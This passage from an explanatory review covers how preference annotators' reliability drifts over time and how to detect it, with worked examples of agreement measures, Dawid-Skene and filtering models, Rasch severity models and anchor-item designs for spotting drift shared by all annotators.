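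The size of the drop after the first minute also fits this explanation. Kappa falls from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. Gradually shifting standards would be unlikely to change so much within an hour and then so little over the rest of the day. However, only 120 tweets had gaps between one minute and one hour, and there is no direct evidence that any student copied.

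Copying would have a similar effect on preference data. If two annotators would normally agree 58% of the time, and one copies the other's answer in a fifth of comparisons, their agreement rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 66%. Abdulmumin and colleagues also suggest shared online sessions, which could make this problem worse. A better test would randomly assign tweets to be labelled on the same day or on different days, and keep the annotators apart in both cases.

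### Agreement that rises after a second rating

Agreement can also rise while annotators contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated the subjectivity of 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. The two annotators' new ratings correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first ratings.

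The choice of texts explains much of the two annotators' apparent drift toward a shared standard. The researchers picked 220 of the 250 texts because one annotator's score had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. Ratings of texts chosen this way are prone to regression to the mean. On all 1,000 texts, the same two annotators' first ratings correlated at 0.627, so the second pass mostly restored their usual level of agreement.

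Across the full dataset, a fourth annotator's scores matched those of the original annotators about as well as theirs matched one another. But on the 250 texts, her scores correlated with the two sets of second ratings at only 0.420 and 0.403. Selection does not easily explain why the two returning annotators agreed so much better with each other than with her, because the researchers had not used any of these ratings to select the texts. Rating a batch of mostly difficult texts may have affected both returning annotators in the same way. One said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity. The fourth annotator may also have understood these texts differently.

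### When annotators see the same AI suggestions

AI suggestions can raise agreement by giving everyone the same starting point. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into segments and mark each as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five that came with AI-suggested segments. Six people labelled each video, three of them with suggestions.

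Gutiérrez and colleagues measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Volunteers with suggestions agreed with one another at 0.67, and those without at 0.62. Individual labels matched the consensus almost equally well, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. The researchers conclude that the suggestions reduced random variation without distorting people's judgment.

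Their consensus is a weak check on that conclusion because it combined the labels of all six people. If the suggestions pulled three of them in the same direction, the consensus would have shifted too. A consensus of only the people who worked without suggestions would be a better standard. The researchers also found that frames within a segment looked more alike when volunteers had suggestions, with an average score of 0.41 instead of 0.28. But they measured this with the same family of image models that produced the suggestions, so the increase could reflect a shift toward the way the AI system segments the videos.

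Preference annotators who consult the same chatbot could also start to give more similar labels. If agreement rises soon after a new tool is introduced, accuracy therefore needs to be checked separately, preferably on comparisons where the tool is known to give the wrong answer.

### Instructions and rewards for agreement

Managers' instructions can also affect agreement. Boykin and Nelson (1981), in *The effects of instructions and calculation procedures on observers' accuracy, agreement*, had 16 observers code videotapes that already had an answer key. They told half of the observers that accuracy was important and the other half that agreement was. Each group scored higher on the measure it was told was important than on the other.

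The second result suggests that observers were making the same mistakes. Two annotators who are each right on 80% of two-choice items, with independent errors, will agree on only 68% of them. Equally accurate annotators who do better than chance but are not perfect will always agree less often than they are right if their errors are independent. If a developer finds 80% accuracy but 90% agreement on the same gold items, the annotators must share many of their errors. They may have copied each other or relied on the same misleading feature, such as length.

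Boykin and Nelson also had the observers calculate agreement scores. The observers overstated agreement in their own data and understated it in data they believed others had collected. The researchers recommend that the experimenter do the calculation. For the same reason, a developer buying preference data should ask the vendor for the individual labels, not just an agreement score.

Feedback can also make agreement and accuracy diverge over time. In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, pairs of observers who learned both how well they agreed with each other and how well they matched an answer key improved on both measures. Pairs who received no feedback got worse on both. Pairs who learned only how well they agreed came to agree more but matched the key less well.

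Observers in all three conditions also agreed more with their own partners than with people in other pairs. Annotators who always work together may develop their own shared rules, so agreement within a team can overstate how well its labels match everyone else's. A developer can check for this by sending some of the same comparisons to different teams. If agreement stays high within teams but falls between them, the teams are drifting apart.

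## How do statistical models track reliability that changes over time?

Gold scores, repeats and agreement each give one number per annotator. A statistical model can combine such numbers into a single estimate of how reliable the annotator was on each date, and then give more weight to labels from people who were reliable at the time. The usual starting point is the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates the correct answers and the annotators' error rates together. It treats the error rates as fixed, so it cannot follow drift. Researchers in machine learning and educational testing have built versions that track changes in reliability over time.

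### Measuring errors without an answer key

A developer can estimate how often annotators are wrong without knowing any correct answers. Suppose three annotators judge the same comparisons, make their errors independently, and are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, whichever response is better. If the first two agree at a rate A₁₂, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each pair of annotators gives one equation like this, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Say the first annotator agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and those two agree with each other 58% of the time. The left-hand sides are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. This gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so the first annotator is right 90% of the time and the others 70%. The equations would fit equally well if everyone were usually wrong, so the developer has to assume that most annotators do better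 than chance.

The Dawid-Skene model applies the same logic to larger groups, more than two possible answers and incomplete data. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, call it a standard model for inferring labels from several annotators. The fitting method, expectation-maximisation, can start with the majority votes as provisional answers. It scores each annotator against those answers, then recalculates the answers with more weight on the annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the recalculation, the probability that j is the correct answer is proportional to

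κ_j × π₁(j, c₁) × π₂(j, c₂) × π₃(j, c₃) × …

Here κ_j is the share of items whose correct answer is j, and π_r(j, c_r) is the probability that annotator r gives the answer c_r when j is correct. If the 90% annotator chooses response A and both 70% annotators choose B, then A gets 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 and B gets 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. A therefore has a 62% probability of being correct, even though most of the annotators chose B.

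The values of π for one annotator form a table called a confusion matrix, and the way the developer codes the answers determines which biases the table can show. The annotator from the earlier examples, with a = 1 and b = 0.6, chooses the longer response 83% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. If the developer codes the answers as "longer" and "shorter", the two error rates are 17% and 40%, which shows the preference for length. If the developer codes them as "left" and "right" in shuffled order, both error rates are about 28%, which looks like slightly low discrimination.

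The calculation fails when annotators share their errors. If everyone's b rises to 0.6, agreement rises slightly and the formula's accuracy estimate rises from 73.1% to 74.5%, even though actual accuracy falls to 71.5%.

### What goes wrong when error rates move

If an annotator is right 95% of the time in the first half of a campaign and 65% in the second, a model with fixed error rates will estimate about 80% accuracy for both halves. The table shows the effect of this when two colleagues, each right 70% of the time, both disagree with that annotator.

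| | Actual accuracy | Chance the annotator is right in such a dispute | Chance under the fixed-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 95% | 78% | 42% |
| Second half | 65% | 25% | 42% |

The fixed-rate model chooses the two colleagues' label throughout. This is correct in the second half, but in the first half the annotator who disagreed with them was probably right. Drift late in a campaign can therefore cause the model to reject good labels from earlier on.

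Fitting a separate model to each fortnight would let the error rate change over time, but each fit would have little data. With 60 gold items, the standard error of a 90% score is about four percentage points. The models below also let the error rate change, but they estimate each period's rate using data from neighbouring periods as well.

### A two-state filter by hand

A filter updates its estimate of an annotator's reliability after every item. The simplest kind has two states, reliable and lapsed. For example, an annotator might make errors on 10% of gold items when reliable and 40% when lapsed, with a 2% chance of switching from one state to the other between consecutive gold items.

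Let p be the probability that the annotator is reliable. The filter first allows for a possible switch:

m = 0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)

After an error, it applies Bayes' rule:

new p = 0.1m / [0.1m + 0.4(1 − m)]

Starting from p = 95%, three errors in a row have the following effect.

| Gold item | Allowing for a switch | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 93% | 77% |
| Second error | 76% | 45% |
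| Third error | 45% | 17% |

For a correct answer, Bayes' rule uses 0.9 and 0.6 in place of 0.1 and 0.4. Correct answers are weaker evidence than errors because even a lapsed annotator gets most items right. An error is four times as likely from a lapsed annotator as from a reliable one, while a correct answer is only 1.5 times as likely from a reliable annotator as from a lapsed one. After the three errors, it takes seven correct answers in a row to bring the probability that the annotator is reliable back above 77%. No run of correct answers, however long, can raise that probability above about 96%, since a lapse could have begun at any moment.

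Later answers also help to estimate when the annotator became unreliable. A second calculation, called smoothing, works backwards through the record to revise the earlier estimates. With all three errors included, the probability that the annotator was reliable at the first error falls from 77% to 23%. For the gold item before that, which the annotator answered correctly, it falls from 95% to 45%. This gives the developer a reason to recheck the ordinary comparisons from that period, including some made before the first visible error.

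The developer has to set the error rates and the switching probability, or estimate them from past logs. A 2% chance of switching means lapses last 50 gold items on average. At six gold items a day, that is more than eight working days, so these settings would suit a long decline better than the 20-image lapse in CIFAR-10H.

### Filters for gradual change

Many annotators will change by degrees. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, let reliability take a small random step at each point in time:

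x_t = x_(t−1) + ε_t

Statistical models track changing reliability with a particle filter, which holds many guesses about an annotator's accuracy at once. After each label, the filter shifts every guess by a small random amount, gives more weight to guesses that fit the new evidence, and drops those that don't. The current estimates also determine which annotators are asked next. Donmez and colleagues report that the method produced better labels than a majority vote of all annotators, and that the filter tracked accuracy "quite well" without gold labels.

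Jung, Park and Lease (2014) point out in *Predicting Next Label Quality* that those results come only from simulation. Choosing annotators by their current reliability estimates also makes recovery harder to detect, because someone whose estimate falls gets less work and the filter then has little new evidence about them. A developer who routes work this way should keep sending a few items to everyone.

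*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) tracks a full confusion matrix for each person. The data come from Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, where volunteers checked images for possible exploding stars. The fixed version of the model keeps a running count of each volunteer's answers for each true label. The counts start with a few imaginary observations so that newcomers do not get extreme estimates. When the true label is uncertain, the model divides the count among the possible labels according to their probabilities.

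In the dynamic version, the log-odds of each answer take a random step between items. The step leaves the current estimate unchanged but makes it less certain, which is equivalent to shrinking the counts of past answers. Suppose an annotator has been right 180 times and wrong 20 times. The log-odds of a right answer are ln 9, or 2.2, with a variance of about 1/180 + 1/20 = 0.056. If the random step adds 0.05 to the variance, it becomes 0.106, which is what about 95 right and 11 wrong answers would give. The estimate is still 90%, but with about half as much evidence behind it, the next answer affects it nearly twice as much. A developer would normally choose a smaller step, which would shrink the counts less. The model discounts old evidence at a rate that depends on how fast the annotator seems to change.

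The dynamic version can also use repeated comparisons, in which one person answers the same question twice. The fixed version excludes them because the two answers are not independent evidence. Simpson and colleagues argue that a long gap between the answers can make it reasonable to treat them as independent, because the person's way of judging may have changed. But annotators may still remember their first answer, in which case the model would give the second too much weight.

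Simpson and colleagues found that their approach far outperformed other established methods of combining the volunteers' labels. This result supports using confusion matrices in general, but it is weaker evidence that the dynamic version correctly identifies when a volunteer's accuracy changed. Testing that would require volunteers whose true accuracy over time was known.

Jung and colleagues use a more flexible equation than a pure random step:

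x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + ε_t

The probability of a correct answer is σ(x_t). When φ is between −1 and 1, x_t tends towards a long-run level of c / (1 − φ). With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, that level is 1, or 73% accuracy. An annotator who has fallen to x = −1, or 27% accuracy, should recover to 31% on the next item and 35% on the one after. This pattern fits a temporary lapse. If the annotator has changed permanently, the model will keep predicting a recovery until someone refits it. A pure random step has no level to return to, so it is better suited to lasting drift.

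A model can also fix the shape of the change in advance. Tu and colleagues assume that an ordinary worker's attention rises over the first tasks, peaks and then declines, and that label quality follows the same pattern. They report better combined labels on their test data, with the clearest effect among ordinary workers and little change among experts or spammers. An annotator who lapses briefly and recovers would not fit a curve with a single peak.

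### What the filters achieved with real workers

The most direct test of these methods is in *Forecasting Crowd Work Quality via Multi-dimensional Features of Workers* (Jung and Lease, 2015), which used data from 54 workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Each worker had made at least 20 judgments for which experts had supplied the answer, and the average was 154. After a worker's first 20 judgments, each model predicted whether the next one would be right, was given the result, and then predicted the one after that.

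| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Accuracy so far | 60% |
| Time-series model (c and φ) | 62% |
| Model with 13 features | 80% |

The time-series model hardly improved on a running average. The workers may still have drifted, because the test is insensitive to many kinds of drift. For example, if a worker is right 70% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, always predicting "right" scores 60% overall. Someone who knew about the decline would score no higher, because "right" is still the best prediction throughout the first half and no prediction beats a coin toss in the second.

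The third method did much better, beating the time-series model for 50 of the 54 workers. Its features include the time-series estimates, the time spent on the last judgment, whether the search topic had just changed and how familiar the worker was with the topic. Some of these describe the material more than the person. A model that accounts for the errors a new topic causes will predict errors well, but a developer looking for drift would want to remove the effect of the topic before checking whether the worker had changed.

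All three methods received the correct answer after every judgment, which would be too expensive in normal work. *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* (Jung and Lease, 2015) addresses this problem by comparing two approaches: using all the gold items at the start and saving some for later checks. With fewer than 25 gold items per worker, spreading them out tended to give better predictions. This is expected if workers change, because a model trained only on the first days has no data on later ones.

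The model also learned from judgments on items without gold answers. Each of these judgments became two training examples, one marked "right" and one marked "wrong", weighted by the estimated probability of each. In one variant, the weights shrink to a half, a third and so on with distance from the last gold item. This improved predictions substantially. But the weights come from the worker's last measured accuracy or from the model's own predictions, so they cannot reveal a new decline in accuracy. Before the next gold item, only a change in behaviour, such as much faster work, could reveal one.

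### Severity models from exam marking

Testing organisations came to the problem from a different direction. They want to give a candidate the score that a marker of average severity would have given. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the essay, the question and the marker. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, the log-odds of the higher one are

θ − δ − β_r − d_k

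θ is the candidate's ability, δ the difficulty of the question, β_r the severity of marker r, and d_k the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below. If these terms add up to 1, the marker gives the higher of the two scores 73% of the time. If the marker's severity then rises by 0.5, the share falls to 62%.

The simplest way to include drift is to subtract another term, β_t, for the average severity of all markers in period t. This can show that marking became harsher overall, but it misses individual drift in opposite directions. If one marker becomes harsher by 0.5 and another more lenient by 0.5, the average doesn't change. A fuller version replaces β_r and β_t with β_rt, a separate severity for each marker in each period. With twenty markers and twelve weekly periods, the model has to estimate 240 severities, many of them from little data.

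Markers can change in accuracy and in how they use the scoring scale, as well as in severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied a model of this family to the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English Literature and Composition, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Some markers showed statistically significant changes in accuracy as the scoring went on, and others changed their use of the scale. Testing many markers one at a time will flag some steady ones by chance, so a developer who copies this approach should look at the size of each change as well as its significance. Changes in scale use matter for preference data when annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, because an annotator who stops using the ends of the scale will appear to see smaller differences between responses.

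The separate severities in the fuller version ignore the order of the periods, although a marker who was harsh on Tuesday will probably be harsh on Wednesday. A Bayesian version of the model links them in a Markov chain:

β_rt ~ Normal(β_r,t−1, σ_r)

The model centres a marker's severity in each period on their severity in the previous one, and σ_r measures how much marker r's severity tends to change between periods. A steady marker has a σ_r near zero, so the model averages over many periods. An erratic marker has a large σ_r, so the model estimates severity in each period mostly from that period's data. The developer can use σ_r as a drift score for each marker and look at the individual periods of anyone whose score is high. If the analyst assumes beforehand that hardly anyone drifts, the model flattens real changes when data are scarce. If the analyst assumes that strong drift is common,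 steady markers appear to drift.

In simulations with known severities, the Markov link reduced the typical error in the estimates by 0.08 when every marker scored every essay and by 0.12 when only two markers scored each essay. The starting severities had a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. Preference campaigns usually have few judgments per comparison, so the link should be most useful there.

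The researchers also tested the model on people. Ten markers scored 134 essays by Japanese university students, a quarter of them each day for four days, in a different random order for each marker. Three more markers followed instructions to change their severity: one became harsher each day, one became more lenient each day, and one alternated. The model recovered all three patterns and gave those markers high drift scores. It also gave a high score to one of the ten ordinary markers, whose severity changed from day to day. Deliberate drift is probably easier to find than accidental drift, and four days of data give little information about any marker's σ_r, but unlike in most studies of drift, the researchers knew who had drifted and how.

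### Sequence models

Filters and Rasch models use equations that an analyst has chosen. A recurrent neural network can instead learn from past records how someone's reliability tends to change. Mou and colleagues built one into a system that either labels an image itself or passes it to a human expert. It passes the image on when

P_t(expert is right | image) ≥ the highest probability the system gives to any label

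The left-hand side depends on time, t. To estimate it, the network keeps a summary of the session so far and updates it with each new image and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. Training requires the correct label and the expert's answer at every position in the sequence.

In their main test on CIFAR-10, Mou and colleagues simulated experts using the accuracy curves of three real CIFAR-10H workers. The system labelled sequences of 50 images, with these average accuracies.

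| Worker whose curve the expert followed | System that ignores time | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall after step 30 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Second worker | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Third worker | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per worker, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

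The last column is the most informative for detecting drift. Without feedback on whether the expert was right, the network lost at most 0.4 points. It had learned in training when this expert usually declines, so the position in the sequence was nearly enough. Feedback was more useful when the simulated expert departed from the usual pattern, adding about 0.6 points during a temporary fall of 15 percentage points in the first worker's accuracy.

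A developer of a preference-data pipeline could learn a daily pattern this way, because each annotator works many days and the pattern can repeat. A decline over a twelve-week campaign happens only once, so a network would have to learn it from earlier campaigns. That might work, but only if those campaigns had similar staff and tasks, and enough gold-standard items to show how accuracy changed. For a first campaign, a filter with two or three adjustable parameters is safer.

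### Adapting the models to paired comparisons

The severity term, which is the main object of the Rasch models, cancels when an annotator compares two responses. The quantities to track are the discrimination a, the weight on length b and the position bias c. Borrowing the Markov chain from the Bayesian Rasch model gives

log-odds of choosing A = a_rt(θ_A − θ_B) + b_rt·x + c_rt·s

ln a_rt ~ Normal(ln a_r,t−1, σ_a,r)

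b_rt ~ Normal(b_r,t−1, σ_b,r)

θ_A and θ_B are the qualities of the two responses, and x and s are the length difference and screen order, as before. The logarithm keeps a positive. Each annotator now has two drift scores, which tell a loss of attention apart from a change of taste, and c can have a third.

Several published models include parts of a method for tracking changes in reliability. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a measure of each rater's quality to the Bradley-Terry model. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judging emotion in images and other media, does something similar for comparisons that allow ties. It estimates each annotator's reliability between 0 and 1, with separate values for different aspects of emotion, and starts by assuming that most annotators are fairly reliable. The model updates these values as comparisons arrive,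 but each value covers all of an annotator's work rather than a particular period. If an annotator becomes less reliable halfway through, the estimate will fall slowly and won't be accurate for either half.

*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) lets an annotator's reliability depend on the pair. The model sorts pairs by how the two objects differ, and gives each annotator a separate probability of reversing the true order for each kind of difference. If length were one of the differences, an annotator who favours long responses would have a higher reversal rate on pairs where the short response is better. A developer could estimate these rates each month to track b without the full model above.

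None of these descriptions of an annotator includes the date, so a developer who wants to track drift in comparisons will probably have to write and test the time-varying part. The test can copy the essay experiment. The developer privately instructs a few annotators to favour longer responses a little more each week, then checks whether their σ_b rises while everyone else's stays low. The developer also needs to keep the instructed annotators' labels out of the training data.

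### How much overlap the models need

A model can compare two annotators only if their work is connected. Otherwise, an annotator with low discrimination can look the same as one who judged pairs closer in quality. If both annotators judge the same pairs, the model can distinguish these cases directly.

The model can place three annotators on one scale if the first shares some comparisons with the second, and the second shares some with the third. The simulations of the Markov model similarly linked every marker to the rest through shared essays, with two or three markers per essay. The estimates were less accurate than when everyone marked everything, but still usable. Random assignment can partly replace shared items. If all annotators draw from the same queue, the quality gaps in their comparisons are the same on average, so a lasting difference in how often they choose the longer response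 must come from the annotators.

Estimating annotators' error rates without gold labels requires at least three annotators. Two annotators give only one agreement rate, and 68% agreement could mean that both are right 80% of the time, or that one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. The three annotators don't all have to judge the same items, as long as each pair has enough items in common.

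Annotators working on different dates should also label some of the same items. In the essay experiment, different markers graded each essay on different days, so the model could compare Monday's marking with Thursday's on the same essays. The 48-hour batches that Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend would leave no items shared between one week and the next, so the model could not identify drift that affects all annotators.

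### Why smoothing delays the detection of abrupt change

In a model designed for gradual drift, the first sign of a sudden change is classed as probable noise. Suppose each week's comparisons measure an annotator's b with a standard error of 0.16, which is roughly what 200 comparisons with a known quality gap of 1 would give, and the model assumes that b moves by about 0.05 a week. After enough weeks, a filter with these settings moves its estimate 27% of the way towards each new measurement. If b jumps from 0 to 0.6 after a team meeting, the estimate responds on average as follows:

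| | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | Typical error for a steady annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed weekly movement of 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Assumed weekly movement of 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

The second setting reacts more than twice as fast in the first week, but its estimates for steady annotators are nearly twice as noisy, which means more false alarms when monitoring 20 people.

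Working backwards through the finished record improves the estimates but blurs the date of a jump. The smoothed curve starts to rise before the meeting and keeps rising after it, so a developer might discard good labels from the week before. If the analyst knows when a likely cause occurred, such as a meeting or a change of guidelines, they can allow a larger step at that point and small steps elsewhere. For jumps with no known cause, they can run a model that switches between states, like the one worked by hand above, alongside the gradual one. If the two models give different results, that is a good reason to check the unsmoothed weekly figures.

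## How can drift shared by all annotators be detected?

Agreement scores and most statistical models of reliability can miss drift that all annotators share, because they compare annotators with one another. To detect it, a developer needs a reference that did not drift with the annotators, such as an old comparison that people judge again, a group not exposed to the suspected cause, or a fact that anyone can check. The right choice depends on the cause, because whatever changed the annotators may have changed the reference too.

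### What could move everyone at once

Among the possible causes of shared drift, common instructions and feedback have the best evidence. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, observers moved their criteria towards those of the assessor they knew was checking them, so one reviewer who comments on everybody's work could plausibly shift the criteria of a whole workforce. But the observers were recording children's behaviour. The closest evidence from text annotation, the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, cannot separate the effect of a question-and-answer session from that of practice.

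Shared working conditions can also shift people's judgments in the same direction. The Norwegian radiologists became more reluctant, on average, to flag an image as a batch went on, so annotators working long shifts might drift together in a similar way. In preference work, the proposed cause is psychological strain, but nobody has yet measured its effect on the labels.

The evidence that shared AI tools cause shared drift is weaker. The volunteers who saw AI-suggested video segments agreed with each other slightly more, but Gutiérrez and colleagues had no independent standard for checking whether the suggestions had biased them.

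Long exposure to the same models' outputs is still only a proposed cause of shared drift. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether weeks of working with better models had raised their workers' expectations, but could not test this. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, arguing from sixty years of behavioural research that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. The last few hundred responses someone has read could be one of those cues, and annotators who work on the same models read similar responses.

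### Groups of observers that drifted apart

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they sent students into classrooms to record children's behaviour and used agreement between the students as proof of quality. *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment* (Kazdin, 1977) reviewed the experiments that had undermined this practice. Kazdin argued that researchers can trust agreement only after removing the biases that can distort it, including observer drift, feedback and the observers' expectations.

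Comparing a group's members with people outside the group can expose a standard that only its members share. Kent et al. (1977), in *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, had three groups of four observers code classroom videotapes for 22 days, using nine categories of disruptive behaviour. Agreement was considerably higher within groups than between them. Agreement was also higher when observers knew when they were being checked and by whom, and when nobody was in the room to prevent cheating.

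Agreement scores may not reveal that two groups of annotators are applying a code differently, as a master's thesis from the same period shows. In *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman (1974) trained 16 students in pairs. One trainer taught four of the pairs and settled every question about the code, while the other four pairs worked out their own interpretations. All the students then coded the same six tapes. Average agreement was 66% under both kinds of training, yet the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour. A researcher who had sent one group to a treated classroom and the other to an untreated one could have mistaken that difference for an effect of the treatment.

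Partners in Wildman's experiment agreed 70% of the time, while students from different pairs with the same kind of training agreed 62% of the time. Agreement rose from 61% in the first two days of data collection to 69% in the last two. Wildman had expected it to fall, and suggests it rose because the students were still learning when the training ended. She also warns that rising agreement probably comes with a change in how people interpret the code, so the early and late records may not be comparable.

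These experiments are better evidence of separate group standards than of drift. The difference between Wildman's two sets of students may have existed from the first day, and she assigned students by when they were free, not at random. A review by O'Leary and Kent, which Wildman quotes, offers stronger evidence of drift. The differences between their groups were large enough to distort a treatment effect, and they were unstable, so a fixed correction for each group would not have removed them.

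Sending the same comparisons to different teams can reveal differences between teams, but it would miss drift that affects every team, such as drift caused by a new guideline or a tiring interface. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, the observers as a whole recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor whenever the checks were secret. Comparing the observers with one another would not have revealed this.

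### The stress hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit framework, published in September 2026, is the most detailed recent proposal about shared drift in preference data. They attribute this drift to a sustained change in the annotators' state, such as distress from violent or abusive material, and predict that strained annotators will come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. They have no data from preference annotators to support this hypothesis, and most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers.

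Distress could affect the labels in two ways. Annotators might carry it over from safety work for the same vendor, in which case their preferences should vary with their past assignments, perhaps with a delay. Or the comparisons might concern abuse or self-harm, in which case the shift should grow within a session as the recent share of such prompts rises. Testing the first route requires a record of each annotator's earlier tasks, which public datasets rarely include.

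The framework separates the size of a shared shift from the precision with which anyone can measure it. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by δ, the pooled share rises by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the rise is three points, however many annotators there are. Correlation between annotators affects the precision. For groups of n people whose judgments correlate at ρ, the effective number of annotators is

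N_eff = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 annotators fall into groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give about as much information as 48 independent annotators. At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number is 25. If each person gives one label, the standard error of a 50% share is 1.6 points for 1,000 independent annotators and 7.2 points for 48. A three-point shift would look clear if the annotators were treated as independent, but it would be too small to distinguish from noise once the correlation is counted. These correlations are illustrative, because no one has measured them among preference annotators.

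Only one of the framework's five predictions directly concerns annotators, namely that a person's preference for validation rises steadily with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Testing it requires private records and some annotators who started late or saw few distressing prompts. Without those annotators, exposure increases with the date, and any other trend over the same period would explain the results equally well.

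The other predictions are about what trained models write, which outsiders can examine. The planned pilot would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly released model, and check whether emotional validation is concentrated in replies to people in distress. Even a clear result would not show that annotators were responsible, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for newly generated comparisons in that model's training and had also written some of the earlier training responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this limit and describe the pilot as a test of their measurements.

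### Why new comparisons alone cannot show shared drift

Suppose annotators judge one set of comparisons in spring and a completely different set in autumn. Between the two, everyone's b, the weight on length, rises from 0 to 0.6. If discrimination is 1 and we leave out screen position, the log-odds of choosing response A in autumn are q + 0.6x, where q is the quality gap and x is the length difference. The analyst doesn't know q and has to estimate it from the same labels. So the analyst can keep b at zero and add 0.6x to every quality gap instead:

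q + 0.6x = (q + 0.6x) + 0·x

| Autumn comparison | Quality gap if annotators drifted (b = 0.6) | Quality gap if they did not (b = 0) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is one unit longer and better | 0.5 | 1.1 | 75% |
| A is one unit longer and worse | −0.5 | 0.1 | 52% |
| A is one unit shorter and better | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

Both explanations give the same probability for every comparison, so they fit any set of labels equally well. The explanation without drift is that the longer responses have improved since spring. That could be true, since a newer model may write longer answers because they are more complete.

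More labels or more annotators won't show whether all the annotators have drifted toward favoring longer responses or the longer responses are better. Pairing each response with several others won't help either, because the analyst can add the bonus for length to each response's own quality score. If annotators differ in how strongly quality affects their choices (their discrimination, a), the two explanations make identical predictions only when each annotator's preference for length (b) has moved in proportion to their a. A developer could look for departures from that proportion, but they would be small, and a slight error in the model could also produce them.

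A single comparison that annotators judge in both periods can separate a change in length bias, b, from a change in the quality gap, q. In one such comparison, response A is one unit longer than B and better by 0.5, and annotators choose it 62% of the time in spring and 75% in autumn. Because the responses are the same, q is unchanged, and the rise of 0.6 in the log-odds must come from b. The analyst can then set b = 0.6 in the autumn model and recover the right quality gaps for all the new comparisons. This assumes that discrimination has stayed at 1. If it may have changed, the developer also needs anchor items in which the longer response is worse.

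One comparison is enough in principle, but sampling error can hide the drift. If 20 people judge it each time, the standard error of the change in log-odds is about 0.7, which is larger than the change itself. Averaging over fifty such comparisons would reduce the standard error to about 0.1, if the judgments are independent.

People have to judge the old comparisons again, because the old labels record only the old standard. Testing organisations must do the same with old essays when they use them to put two years' exams on one scale. Liao et al., in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, found large errors when the essays kept their original marks. Having one new marker score them again worked about as well as having two, so a developer may be able to save money by spreading new judgments over more of the old comparisons instead of collecting two for each.

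Shared drift can also be detected without repeating any comparison. In an equivalent-groups design, a testing organisation assumes that two large random samples from one population are equally able, so a difference in their marks must come from the test or the marking. *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) reports about the same level of error for this design as for essays that markers had scored again. For preference data, the developer can keep the spring models running, draw new prompts at random from the spring pool, and have annotators compare the new responses. The quality gap in each pair is unknown, but the average difference in quality between longer and shorter responses should be the same as in spring. Annotators cannot remember these new pairs, but the developer will need more of them than it would repeated pairs, because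 the pairs differ by chance between the two periods.

Some decisions don't require measuring the drift. In the study of "rather than" by Zamaraeva and colleagues, one annotator's share of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. But the items came in random order, so the jump affected all groups of items alike, and one of the study's main contrasts between groups did not change significantly. Similarly, a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can mix both models' responses in one queue. This protects the ranking if the drift affects both models equally. If annotators have come to prefer longer answers and one model writes longer answers, the ranking will drift too.

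### What each outside reference assumes

Comparing annotators' new judgments with their old ones on the same items measures change since the old judgments were made. The developer has to assume that annotators had finished their early learning by then, and that memory or familiarity doesn't change their choices on a second reading.

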